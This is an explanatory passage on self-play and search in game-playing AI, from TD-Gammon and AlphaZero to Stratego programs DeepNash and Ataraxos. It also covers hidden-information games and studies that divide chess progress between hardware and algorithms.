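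The program avoids the ceiling on imitation by training its network to copy moves chosen with the help of a search, which are usually better than the moves the network would choose alone. As the network improves, so does the search that relies on it. The network also learns from the result of each game, which keeps the training directed at winning. Even AlphaGo Zero's first games, which it played almost at random, had a winner from which the network could learn.

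Two further measures kept the cycle from stalling. The program added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move might be tried. A new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one before it could generate training games.

A program that plays against itself is still limited by its examples if it is trained to match them. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses methods that are called self-play but train a language model to match a fixed set of example answers. It shows that these methods are a form of imitation.

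### TD-Gammon

Twenty-five years before AlphaGo Zero, Gerald Tesauro of IBM showed that a program could learn a difficult game largely from self-play. He described the first results for backgammon in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992). His earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 computer championship, but played only at a strong intermediate level.

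The new program, TD-Gammon, used a network that estimated the outcome of the game from a given position. It played both sides, considering every legal move and choosing the one with the best estimated outcome for the side to move. After each move, training shifted the estimates for earlier positions toward the estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, it shifted them toward the actual result. If the estimate rose sharply after a move, the positions before it had probably been better than the network had estimated.

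Tesauro could therefore compare imitation with self-play fairly directly. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a small network given only the positions of the pieces matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games against itself. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade, the self-taught program far surpassed Neurogammon. Human knowledge was still useful for describing the board, even though the program no longer copied human moves.

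A later version of TD-Gammon stopped improving after about 1.5 million training games, according to the Wikipedia article *TD Gammon*. Tech Monitor reported that the program ran on an IBM RS/6000 workstation.

TD-Gammon reached parity with a former world champion but did not clearly surpass the best people, so it fell short of the stricter standard for "superhuman". In late 1991, its first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three world-class players. A later version, which also searched a little way ahead, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Robertie thought it would be the favourite in a long contest because it never got tired, and that some of its new strategies improved on the way experts played.

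### AlphaGo

Go remained too difficult for such methods for much longer. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so exhaustive search is impossible, and nobody had found a good formula for judging who was ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the later success to two advances. Monte Carlo tree search appeared in 2006 and made Go programs much stronger, but they then stayed around strong amateur level for years. By 2013, graphics processors (GPUs) were fast enough for a neural network to learn Atari games from the screen image, which overturned a common belief that such networks were too slow and inaccurate for games.

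AlphaGo learned first by imitating people and then by playing against itself. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a policy network on nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an internet server. After about three weeks of training on 50 GPUs, it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then had a copy of the network play 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself over one day, and adjusted it to make moves that led to wins more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

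They first trained the value network on human games, but it memorised the results because all the positions in a game share the same winner. So they generated another 30 million games of self-play and took one position from each. Training on these positions took a week.

Search accounted for much of AlphaGo's strength. On the Elo scale that Silver and colleagues used, the imitation network was rated 1517 when it chose moves without searching. The complete program, with both networks and the search, was rated 2890 on one machine and 3140 on many machines with a total of 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. In October 2015, the multi-machine version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0.

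The imitation network guided the search better than its self-taught copy did, even though the copy was stronger when playing without search. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

The version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 had larger networks and ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. DeepMind also trained its value network on games played by the complete program, and repeated this step several times. AlphaGo Zero later used a similar cycle.

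AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became famous because it broke a rule that Go players learn as children. They are taught to play a shoulder hit, a diagonal approach to an opposing stone, only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played one on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who led the project, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and players now regard it as reasonable. AlphaGo's training began with human games, yet it found a move that the people who played those games would have rejected.

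### AlphaGo Zero's three days

AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After 36 hours of training it had passed the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it defeated that version 100–0. Both programs had the two-hour time limit used in the match with Lee. AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with 4 TPUs, so it did not win by using more computing power during the games.

Silver and colleagues also tested the value of self-play directly by training an identical network to predict human moves instead. This network predicted moves in professional games more accurately than AlphaGo Zero, at 54% against 49%, but AlphaGo Zero played better and was beating it within the first day of training.

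Games from different stages of training show what the program learned. After three hours, it tried to capture stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it handled territory and the survival of groups of stones. It found many of the standard corner sequences that players had refined over centuries, then dropped some for variations of its own, which professionals have since studied. Yet it was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn in their first lessons.

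A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program had a rating of 5185. Its network alone, without search, was rated 3055, 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui by searching with 176 GPUs. Through training, the network had learned to play almost as well without search as the older program did with it.

The figure of three days describes the final training run and leaves out a great deal of work:

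- **Computing.** The program played 4.9 million games in those three days. Silver and colleagues list 64 GPUs for training the network but do not give the hardware that played the games. An essay on the blog Modern Descartes, *AlphaGo Zero*, estimates it from the other figures. About 5 million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move, take 500 million seconds, or nearly 6,000 days. To fit this into three days would take about 2,000 TPUs working in parallel.
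- **Earlier runs.** DeepMind set the constants of the search with the help of a network from a preliminary run.
- **Network design.** A newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points in a separate test. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.
- **People.** The paper has 17 authors, many of whom had worked on the first AlphaGo. One of them is Fan Hui, the champion whom it had beaten.

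A team with the same plan in 1987 would have lacked the computers to run it and the search method it depends on.

### AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero still relied on a few properties of Go, such as that rotating the board gives an equivalent position. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, did not rely on these and used almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It trained a separate network for each game. For each one, 5,000 TPUs generated the training games and 64 newer TPUs trained the network.

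| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
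| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero's first run |

AlphaZero's opponents in these matches, Stockfish and Elmo, were among the strongest programs for their games. The best human players could no longer compete with such programs, so beating them was a harder test than beating a human champion. In chess, AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points over Stockfish. That lead is clear but small compared with the gap that already separated Stockfish from the best human players.

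AlphaZero reached this level while examining only about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish and 200 million for Deep Blue twenty years earlier. It made up for the difference by better judging which moves to examine. Stockfish and Deep Blue relied on chess features that people had designed and tuned over many years. Silver and colleagues instead trained AlphaZero for nine hours, although on more chips than most other laboratories could have afforded.

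### What the method requires

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but its program contained the exact rules of Go. The search uses them at every step to list the legal moves and work out the position each one leads to. If the program's rules differed from those of the real game, the search would choose moves that were excellent under the program's rules but not necessarily in the real game. The search also requires that players can see the whole position, which they can't in a game with hidden cards.

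The program also needs a fast simulator, a program that plays out the consequences of moves. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run. At 250 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that required about two trillion simulations. A person playing one game an hour without stopping would need about 560 years to play that many games. Board games make this possible because a computer can update the board almost instantly and losing a game does no harm. As *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* notes, learning from trial and error alone is often impractical where each trial is slow or expensive. Imitation is then useful despite its ceiling, because it gives the system a reasonable starting point.

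The last requirement is an unambiguous score. In Go, human players usually stop when they agree on who controls which area, and the ordinary scoring rules are not well defined if play ends before the boundaries are settled. DeepMind therefore used the Tromp-Taylor rules for training, which a computer can apply to any final board. With a vaguer score, the network would have learned to produce whatever the program counted as a win.

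In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. The rules of Go are enough to simulate a game and score the result. To search for new materials this way, researchers first have to build a model of how a material behaves, check that the model is accurate enough, and decide which properties to reward.

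## Why did games with hidden information take so much longer?

AlphaZero's search rates a move by the value of the position it leads to. In chess and Go, that value depends only on the board and on how both sides play from there. When players hide cards or pieces from each other, the value also depends on what the opponent can infer, and therefore on what a player would have done with different cards. Programs beat leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, the year AlphaGo Zero appeared, but poker players hide only a few cards. Programs did not beat top players at Stratego, a board game in which each player hides 40 pieces, until 2025.

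### A bluffing game

A very small card game shows the problem. Ann and Bob each put one chip into a pot. Ann draws an ace or a queen, with equal chances, and only she sees it. Both know that Bob holds a king. Ann can check or bet one more chip. If she checks, they compare cards and the higher one takes the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose the chip he put in, or call by adding another chip, after which they compare cards.

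With an ace, Ann should always bet, because she wins one chip if Bob folds and two if he calls. With a queen, she loses one chip if she checks. If she bets with the queen, she is bluffing, and she wins one chip if Bob folds but loses two if he calls.

Suppose Ann has bet. If she bets with a share b of her queens, then b/(1 + b) of her bets are bluffs, and Bob's average results are these:

| Ann bets with a queen | Share of her bets that are bluffs | Bob's result if he calls | Bob's result if he folds |
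|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| one time in three | 1/4 | −1 | −1 |
| always | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |

In all three rows, Bob sees the same thing, a king in his hand and a bet from Ann, but calling loses him two chips on average in the first row and nothing in the last. The difference comes from what Ann would have done with a queen, which matters even when she holds the ace. A value network like AlphaZero's gives each position one number. That number can be right for only one rate of bluffing, and Ann's rate keeps changing as she learns. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, state the general rule that the value of a decision depends on how the players would have acted earlier with other hidden information and on how they will act later.

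Ann's best plan is to bluff with one queen in three, and Bob's is to call two bets in three. Ann then wins a third of a chip per hand on average, and neither player can do better if only that player changes plans. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows their half of the pair loses no more on average than the advantage the rules give the other side.

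Even a search with perfectly accurate values would not find this plan by picking the best move. When Bob calls two times in three, a bluff is worth 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1, the same as checking, so comparing the values gives Ann no reason to bluff a third of the time instead of never. But if she never bluffs, Bob can fold to every bet and cut her winnings to zero.

### Why self-play goes in circles

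Suppose each player repeatedly switches to the best reply to the other's latest strategy. If Ann always bluffs, Bob's best reply is to call every time. Against a Bob who always calls, a bluff loses two chips and checking loses one, so Ann stops bluffing. Bob then folds to every bet, because she now bets only with aces. Every bluff would then win a chip, so Ann goes back to bluffing with every queen. Each change improved a player's result against the opponent's current strategy, yet after four changes both players are back where they started. Making smaller changes doesn't solve the problem, because Ann's bluffing rate and Bob's calling rate then circle around one third and two thirds without settling there.

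One remedy is to train against a collection of past versions, so that a strategy has to work against more than the latest opponent. Another is regularization, an extra term in training that rewards unpredictable play or penalises moving far from some reference strategy. Suppose each player in the bluffing game receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of their choice. Entropy measures unpredictability and is highest when both options are equally likely. With τ = 1, neither player gains by changing strategy when the bluffing rate is 55% and the calling rate is 60%. With τ = 0.1, those rates are 37% and 68%, close to the true answer without the bonus, 33% and 67%. A larger bonus makes the circling easier to stop but leaves the players with worse strategies.

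### Poker and video games

Poker researchers made search work by adding to each position the probabilities that an observer who knows both players' strategies would assign to each possible hand. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through an example with three cards. If a player always checks with a jack or a queen and checks two times in three with a king, then after a check the probabilities are 37.5% for the jack, 37.5% for the queen and 25% for the king. Once a network receives these probabilities as part of its input, the position has a definite value again. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) uses this idea to build a poker program, ReBeL, that learns and searches much as AlphaZero does.

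The computation needed grows with the number of things a player might be hiding. In Texas hold'em, each player has one of 1,326 possible two-card hands, which is a manageable number, while a Stratego player can arrange their pieces in more than 10^33 ways.

Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first program to beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of the two-player game against four specialists and won by a wide margin, after using millions of processor-core hours on a supercomputer. Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player tables over 10,000 hands. It had computed its basic strategy in eight days on a single 64-core server. At the points where its search stopped, Pluribus considered several ways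 its opponents might play on, so it did not need to assign each position a single value. Poker has no ranking as reliable as that of chess, and luck hides differences in skill for thousands of hands, so these results show that the programs beat some of the best players but do not rule out a better human player.

Video games hide information too, since players see only the parts of the map near their own units. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between teams of five. Over ten months of training it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than one hundred characters. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) notes that OpenAI Five learned partly from games against its past versions and from rewards its designers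 wrote for progress during a game.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II using a more elaborate setup, a league in which some agents trained only to find the weaknesses of others. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs. AlphaStar defeated strong professionals but never surpassed the very best players. Both projects needed a large company's computers and dealt with circling by adding other mechanisms to self-play instead of making self-play itself stable.

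### Stratego and DeepNash

Stratego players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on the four rows nearest them on a ten-by-ten board, then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and usually the one with the higher rank survives. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag. A good player therefore spends much of the game working out what her opponent's pieces are from how they move, while moving her own in ways that reveal little about them.

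DeepMind began working with Vincent de Boer, a former three-time world champion, in June 2021 and presented its program DeepNash the following year. Julien Perolat, Bart De Vylder and Karl Tuyls led the team. Sokota and colleagues say the effort took dozens of researchers several years and used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

DeepNash does not search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the methods that had worked in poker required too much computation for a game of this size. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) describes DeepNash's training as a repeated cycle of three steps. The program first changes the game by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. It then learns by self-play until its strategy for the changed game stabilizes. That strategy becomes the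 new reference. In the bluffing game, each cycle would bring the players closer to bluffing a third of the time and calling two thirds of the time.

DeepNash learned to bluff and to leave some pieces unmoved for long stretches so its opponent couldn't identify them. Its makers counted 50 of the games it played on the website Gravon, of which it won 42 (84%). Physics Today reported these as wins against human experts.

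Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival program, give reasons to doubt that label. Most serious players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents did not know that they were facing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. Sokota and colleagues have an interest in criticizing a competitor, but the results support the conclusion that DeepNash was strong, though not as strong as the top humans.

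### Ataraxos

Samuel Sokota of Carnegie Mellon and Gabriele Farina of MIT led the group of six academics behind the program Ataraxos. The group released a preprint in November 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Like AlphaZero, Ataraxos learns from scratch by playing itself and searches before each move, but its designers changed both the learning and the search to handle hidden pieces.

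**The policy and value networks.** A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, and a move network gives a probability for each legal move. Both also predict the result of the game. Over 163 million games, training raised the probability of decisions that led to better results than predicted and lowered the probability of the others.

**Regularization and update size.** Training penalizes the move network for straying from a player who picks a movable piece at random and then moves it at random. The penalty starts strong and the updates start large, and both shrink together as training continues. Large updates with a weak penalty would make self-play go in circles or become chaotic. If the penalty stayed strong, the program would keep playing too randomly, and if the updates were small from the beginning, training would take too long. Sokota and colleagues compare the randomness to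 a reserve of energy. When they reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play became predictable, it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit.

After self-play, the researchers trained another network, called the belief network, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from everything a player can see, including how each piece has moved. They had the right answers because a computer had played both sides. In a real game, the belief network generates complete arrangements that fit the evidence, producing likelier ones more often, so the program doesn't have to list all 10^33 possibilities.

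**Search.** Before each move, Ataraxos samples such arrangements. It tries each candidate move in them, plays on for up to 40 moves using the move network for both sides, and averages the predicted results. The match version played 1,000 of these continuations per decision, which took about 1.3 seconds. Ataraxos then adjusts the move network's probabilities by one training step, for the current decision only, and picks its move at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

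A position in these games has no value of its own, so the search estimates values by assuming that copies of Ataraxos have played both sides from the start. These estimates can be wrong because a human opponent may have played quite differently, so the final step also penalizes large departures from the network's original probabilities.

Without that penalty, the search played much worse than the move network did alone. On the Elo scale that Sokota and colleagues used, the network alone was rated 2095, and the full search raised this to 2218. The rating was 2148 when they replaced the trained beliefs with those that would fit an opponent who moves at random. It fell to 1733 when they removed the penalty, which keeps the search close to the network. The search then chose moves by the highest estimate, which works well in chess, but here it found moves that worked against quirks of its own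 network and failed against other opponents.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The games took place over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He also knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. De Boer considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos.

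A significance test measures how easily luck alone could produce such a score. Leave out the draws and suppose that each player was equally likely to win each of the other 16 games, like 16 tosses of a fair coin. There are 2^16 = 65,536 equally likely sequences of results. Ataraxos wins all 16 games in one of them and exactly 15 in another 16. The chance of a result at least this good is therefore

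p = (1 + 16) / 65,536 ≈ 0.00026

or about one in 3,900. This number, the p-value, is the probability of the result if the players were equal. It is not the probability that they are equal.

Counting draws as half points, Ataraxos scored 17 out of 20, or 85%. The Elo formula converts a score s into a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)), which gives a lead of about 300 points. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only twenty games. A rough 95% interval for the score runs from 73% to 97%, or a lead of about 170 to more than 600 points. Sokota and colleagues also warn that Elo fits Stratego imperfectly, since the randomness in good play can make the margin between two players smaller than their results against a third player would predict.

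They add that the coin-toss calculation assumes the games were independent, when they were far from it. Niemeijer changed his approach from game to game in response to what he had seen. Learning about a fixed opponent should have helped him as the match went on, making the test harder for Ataraxos, but a bad plan or a loss of confidence could also have hurt him for several games. The exact p-value therefore deserves little weight. The margin of victory is more convincing, because even the best players beat each other only narrowly, according to Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship.

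Ataraxos also played 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship, who played in a wider range of styles. It won 38 and lost 2.

The group also built a version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Without search, the program beat Niemeijer 26 to 21, with 3 draws. By the same test, equal players would produce a result at least that good about 28% of the time, so that series alone is weak evidence that the program was stronger. With search, it beat him 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had already played 50 games against a program with the same setups and a similar style. Equal players would produce a result at least that good less than 1% of the time.

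AI has also surpassed humans at other games with hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board. Obscuro relies on new search techniques, so Ataraxos's approach is not the only one that works.

### Generals.io

In June 2026, Matej Straka, a doctoral student at Charles University in Prague, and two colleagues released an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game with a few thousand active players. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Armies grow over time, and the first player to capture the other's general wins. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and army size.

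The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs. It started from random play, played only against its current self, and received a reward only for winning. Random players on a large map almost never find the enemy general, so the two generals started a few cells apart and were placed farther apart as the agent improved.

The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, a lead of about 180 Elo points. It also beat shimatetsu, who shares the highest rating any human reached in the test period, by 32 to 18, a lead of about 100 points. The p-value is below 10^−14 for the first series and 0.032 for the second, which means equal players would produce a score like the second about once in 30 series. Unlike AlphaStar, the agent could not issue more commands than a person, because the game allows one move every half second. During play, it ran on a laptop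 without a GPU.

The agent also came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month test. Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's Elo ratings from 173,776 games, and the agent led by 137 to 156 points. The certainty of that lead depends on the step size K. The chance that somebody else was at least as strong was 0.3% with K = 10, but 25% with K = 40, where the rating reflects only about the last ten games. The results against the two strongest humans are better evidence because they don't depend on the choice of K.

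### What made the recent results cheap?

Enough has been published about both versions of the Stratego effort to compare them. Sokota and colleagues estimated the costs at 2025 prices, and the length of DeepNash's training is one of its authors' recollection.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost of the training run | $3 million to $4.5 million | less than $8,000 |
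| Games of self-play | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Search before each move | no | yes |

Part of the difference in cost comes from a fast simulator the group wrote, which runs on GPUs and makes millions of moves a second. In an Ars Technica article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), Farina pointed out that academics do not have access to whole fields of GPUs. Ataraxos also learned more from each game, playing about 34 times fewer games than DeepNash and ending up stronger. If the total cost fell roughly 500-fold, cheaper games account for a factor of about 15, and the rest comes from needing fewer of them.

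In Generals.io, the simulator mattered more. In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026), Straka describes an earlier attempt for his master's thesis, when his simulator ran at about 3,500 steps a second. That agent began by imitating 16,320 games between strong players, which took it into the top 150. Plain self-play then taught it a single, very aggressive style, which players who knew how to defend could beat. Adding rewards for gaining land and armies, and a pool of three past versions as opponents, brought it into the top 25, but it still won only about 10% of its games against the very best players.

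The new simulator runs more than 40 million steps a second on one GPU. The final agent trained on 260 billion steps, about 1,800 times the first agent's 143 million. Straka could then drop the human games, the extra rewards and the pool of opponents, which he now regards as workarounds for a lack of experience. In the later paper's experiments, however, extra rewards still sped up learning, giving a lead of 150 Elo points after one day of training and about 90 after two. He had also switched to a different type of network, so the faster simulator may not explain all of the improvement.

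Simpler methods also helped. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) reports on a study by Max Rudolph, Sokota, Farina and others. They compared policy gradient methods with algorithms designed for hidden information. Policy gradient methods are general-purpose techniques that shift probability toward actions that turn out well. The researchers used five games with up to 30 billion states and measured exploitability, which is how much a player loses to an opponent who knows its strategy but not its cards. In the bluffing game, Bob loses one chip a hand if he always folds and Ann always bluffs, compared with a third of a chip if he plays correctly.

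Networks trained with policy gradients were harder to exploit and won the direct matches. Sokota said the field had assumed the specialised algorithms were better, partly because nobody had done the engineering needed to test this properly. Earlier studies had typically measured exploitability only in games about 100,000 times smaller. So for some years, researchers may have made these games harder for themselves by using methods that were more complicated but no better.

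The low prices also exclude the cost of earlier research. Sokota and co-authors published the theory behind Ataraxos's matched updates in 2023 and the theory behind its search in 2024. Straka's agent also builds on Ataraxos, which is the source of its network type, its practice of training only on the most informative moves, and the exact value of one setting (0.267). The experiments in the Generals.io paper used about 3,550 GPU-hours, including 672 to train the final agent. That total doesn't include development runs or salaries.

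Stratego was still unsolved in 2022 because researchers lacked a way to keep self-play stable without making it very slow, and a way to search without listing everything the opponent might be hiding. A shortage of computing power does not explain the delay, since DeepNash used hundreds of times more than Ataraxos and did not reach the top. This comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the two programs also differ in their networks, chips and software. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between them, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

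Like AlphaZero, these programs depend on a simulator, and Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to be useful in other strategic problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. Eugene Vinitsky, a co-author of both studies, says hidden information matters in military operations, trading and negotiation. But a negotiation has no rulebook from which to program a simulator, and it may be impossible to list everything the other side could want, as one can list the possible hands in a card game.

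## How much of the progress came from faster computers and how much from better methods?

Estimates of how much of the progress in computer chess came from faster computers range from about a quarter to almost nine tenths. Faster computers and better methods depend on each other, as they did when the cost of a strong Stratego program fell, so the answer depends on how a researcher separates them. The range isn't due to a shortage of data, since few fields have kept such good records for so long.

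### Swapping programs and computers

The most direct test runs an old and a new program on both an old and a new computer. Suppose the four combinations had these ratings, which are invented:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2000 | 2300 |
| New program | 2200 | 2900 |

The new program on the new computer is rated 900 Elo points higher than the old program on the old computer. Switching to the new computer adds 300 points to the old program, which suggests that hardware accounts for a third of the progress, but it adds 700 points to the new program, which suggests 78%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 400 of the 900 points appear only when the new program runs on the new computer, and there is no rule for dividing those points between hardware and methods.

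In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) attributes such points to adaptation, because programmers design for the computers they expect people to use. He offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran the test convincingly in both directions.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well a modern chess program would have played on older computers. He limited how many positions Stockfish 8, which has no neural network, could search. He rated the slowed versions by playing them against each other and against older programs, then worked out which computers could have run them. Stockfish reached a rating of 2850, about Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second. A 486 home computer from 1994 could manage 70 million. With the right program, an ordinary PC could therefore have matched the champion three years before Deep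 Blue beat him with its custom chips. Hippke puts the modern program's advantage at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing.

These figures are rough. The dates could be off by two years, and Hippke did not reduce the memory to what an old PC would have had. He also slowed Stockfish down only while it played. Its programmers had developed it on much faster machines, so the test does not show that a team in 1994 could have written it.

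The opposite test is harder to run, as Hippke found in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He ran Rebel 6, an old program from a series once among the strongest, on a modern computer, and it lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish. The Elo formula gives no value for a score of zero, so the result shows that the gap is large but not how large. He then compared two versions of Stockfish released about eight years apart. Version 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as version 13. Good home computers had become only about eight times faster in that period, and that speedup was worth 189 Elo points to version 3.

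The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke divided the 189 points gained from faster hardware by each gap and concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress. This is probably too high, because both gaps compare the versions at equal computing speed and so include only the gain from software. The total progress is each gap plus the 189 points from hardware. Hardware's share is then 189/(189 + 379), or 33%, on the public list and 23% in the team's tests. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, though he expects longer ones to give similar results.

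### Comparing performance with computing used

Few old programs still run, so most long-term estimates rely on historical records. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on how well programs performed and how much computing power they used. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the gain in performance from a tenfold increase in computing power.

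| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

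The oil figure accounts for drilling becoming harder as companies used up the easy sites. The protein figure is weak because Thompson and colleagues found usable data on computing for only five programs in about 200 papers, and they had to estimate the computing used by one of them.

The percentages show how closely performance followed computing, not how much of the progress computing caused. Chess programmers had both faster machines and better methods in almost every decade. Without a separate measure of methods, the fitted line counts many of the gains from better methods as gains from computing. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for computing implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They defend the causal claim by pointing to tests in which engineers give the same forecasting program more computing and get better forecasts. These tests show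 that computing helps, but not that it caused 88% of the progress in chess.

Another problem is that the chess data measure computing in positions searched per second. By that measure, AlphaZero used about a thousandth as much computing as Stockfish, although its neural network did far more arithmetic for each position.

An earlier survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), subtracted an estimate of the gain from hardware from total progress and attributed the rest to methods. It covered games, logic problems, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and related problems, and machine learning. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the progress. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from hardware.

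The chess records show why Grace calls these estimates noisy. In 2008, the Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many processor cores. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, so the top rating jumped for both reasons. The average program on the list gained 120 points, which gives a rough idea of how much the hardware contributed. Grace also warns that people tend to keep and publish records where progress has been fast. Some of her physics figures come from a report written to argue for large simulations.

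For chess over the long run, Grace's estimate of about half is more believable than 88%, because she at least tried to separate the two contributions. Hippke's lower share covers only 2013 to 2021, when extra speed brought smaller gains than in the early decades.

### What the next 500 points cost

The studies agree much better on another point: steady gains in strength need exponentially growing computing. If every tenfold increase adds 242 points, then adding 500 points takes

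10^(500/242) ≈ 116 times as much computing.

Raising a chess program's rating by 500 points takes 116 times as much computing, and raising it by another 500 takes 116 times as much again, or about 13,500 times the original amount. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing used for chess grew by 38% a year. At that rate, hardware alone would take about 15 years to add 500 points.

Part of the reason is that searching deeper requires much more computing power. Grace cites an estimate that searching one ply deeper requires a computer six times as fast. In experiments with the program Belle in the 1970s, each additional ply raised its rating by about 200 points between 1400 and 2000, and by less above that.

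The historical data mix programs that used different methods, so they can't show how much more computing helps when the method stays the same. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Ten times as much training computing raised a program's rating by about 500 points, until it approached perfect play. This gain was the same on every board, but each step up in board size required seven times as much computing for perfect play.

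A Hex program with twice its opponent's computing won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that a player with twice the computing would also win two thirds of the time if each player simply drew one random number per unit of computing and the highest number won. He suggests that programs may likewise have a pool of strategies that grows with computing, but he thinks the match could be a coincidence.

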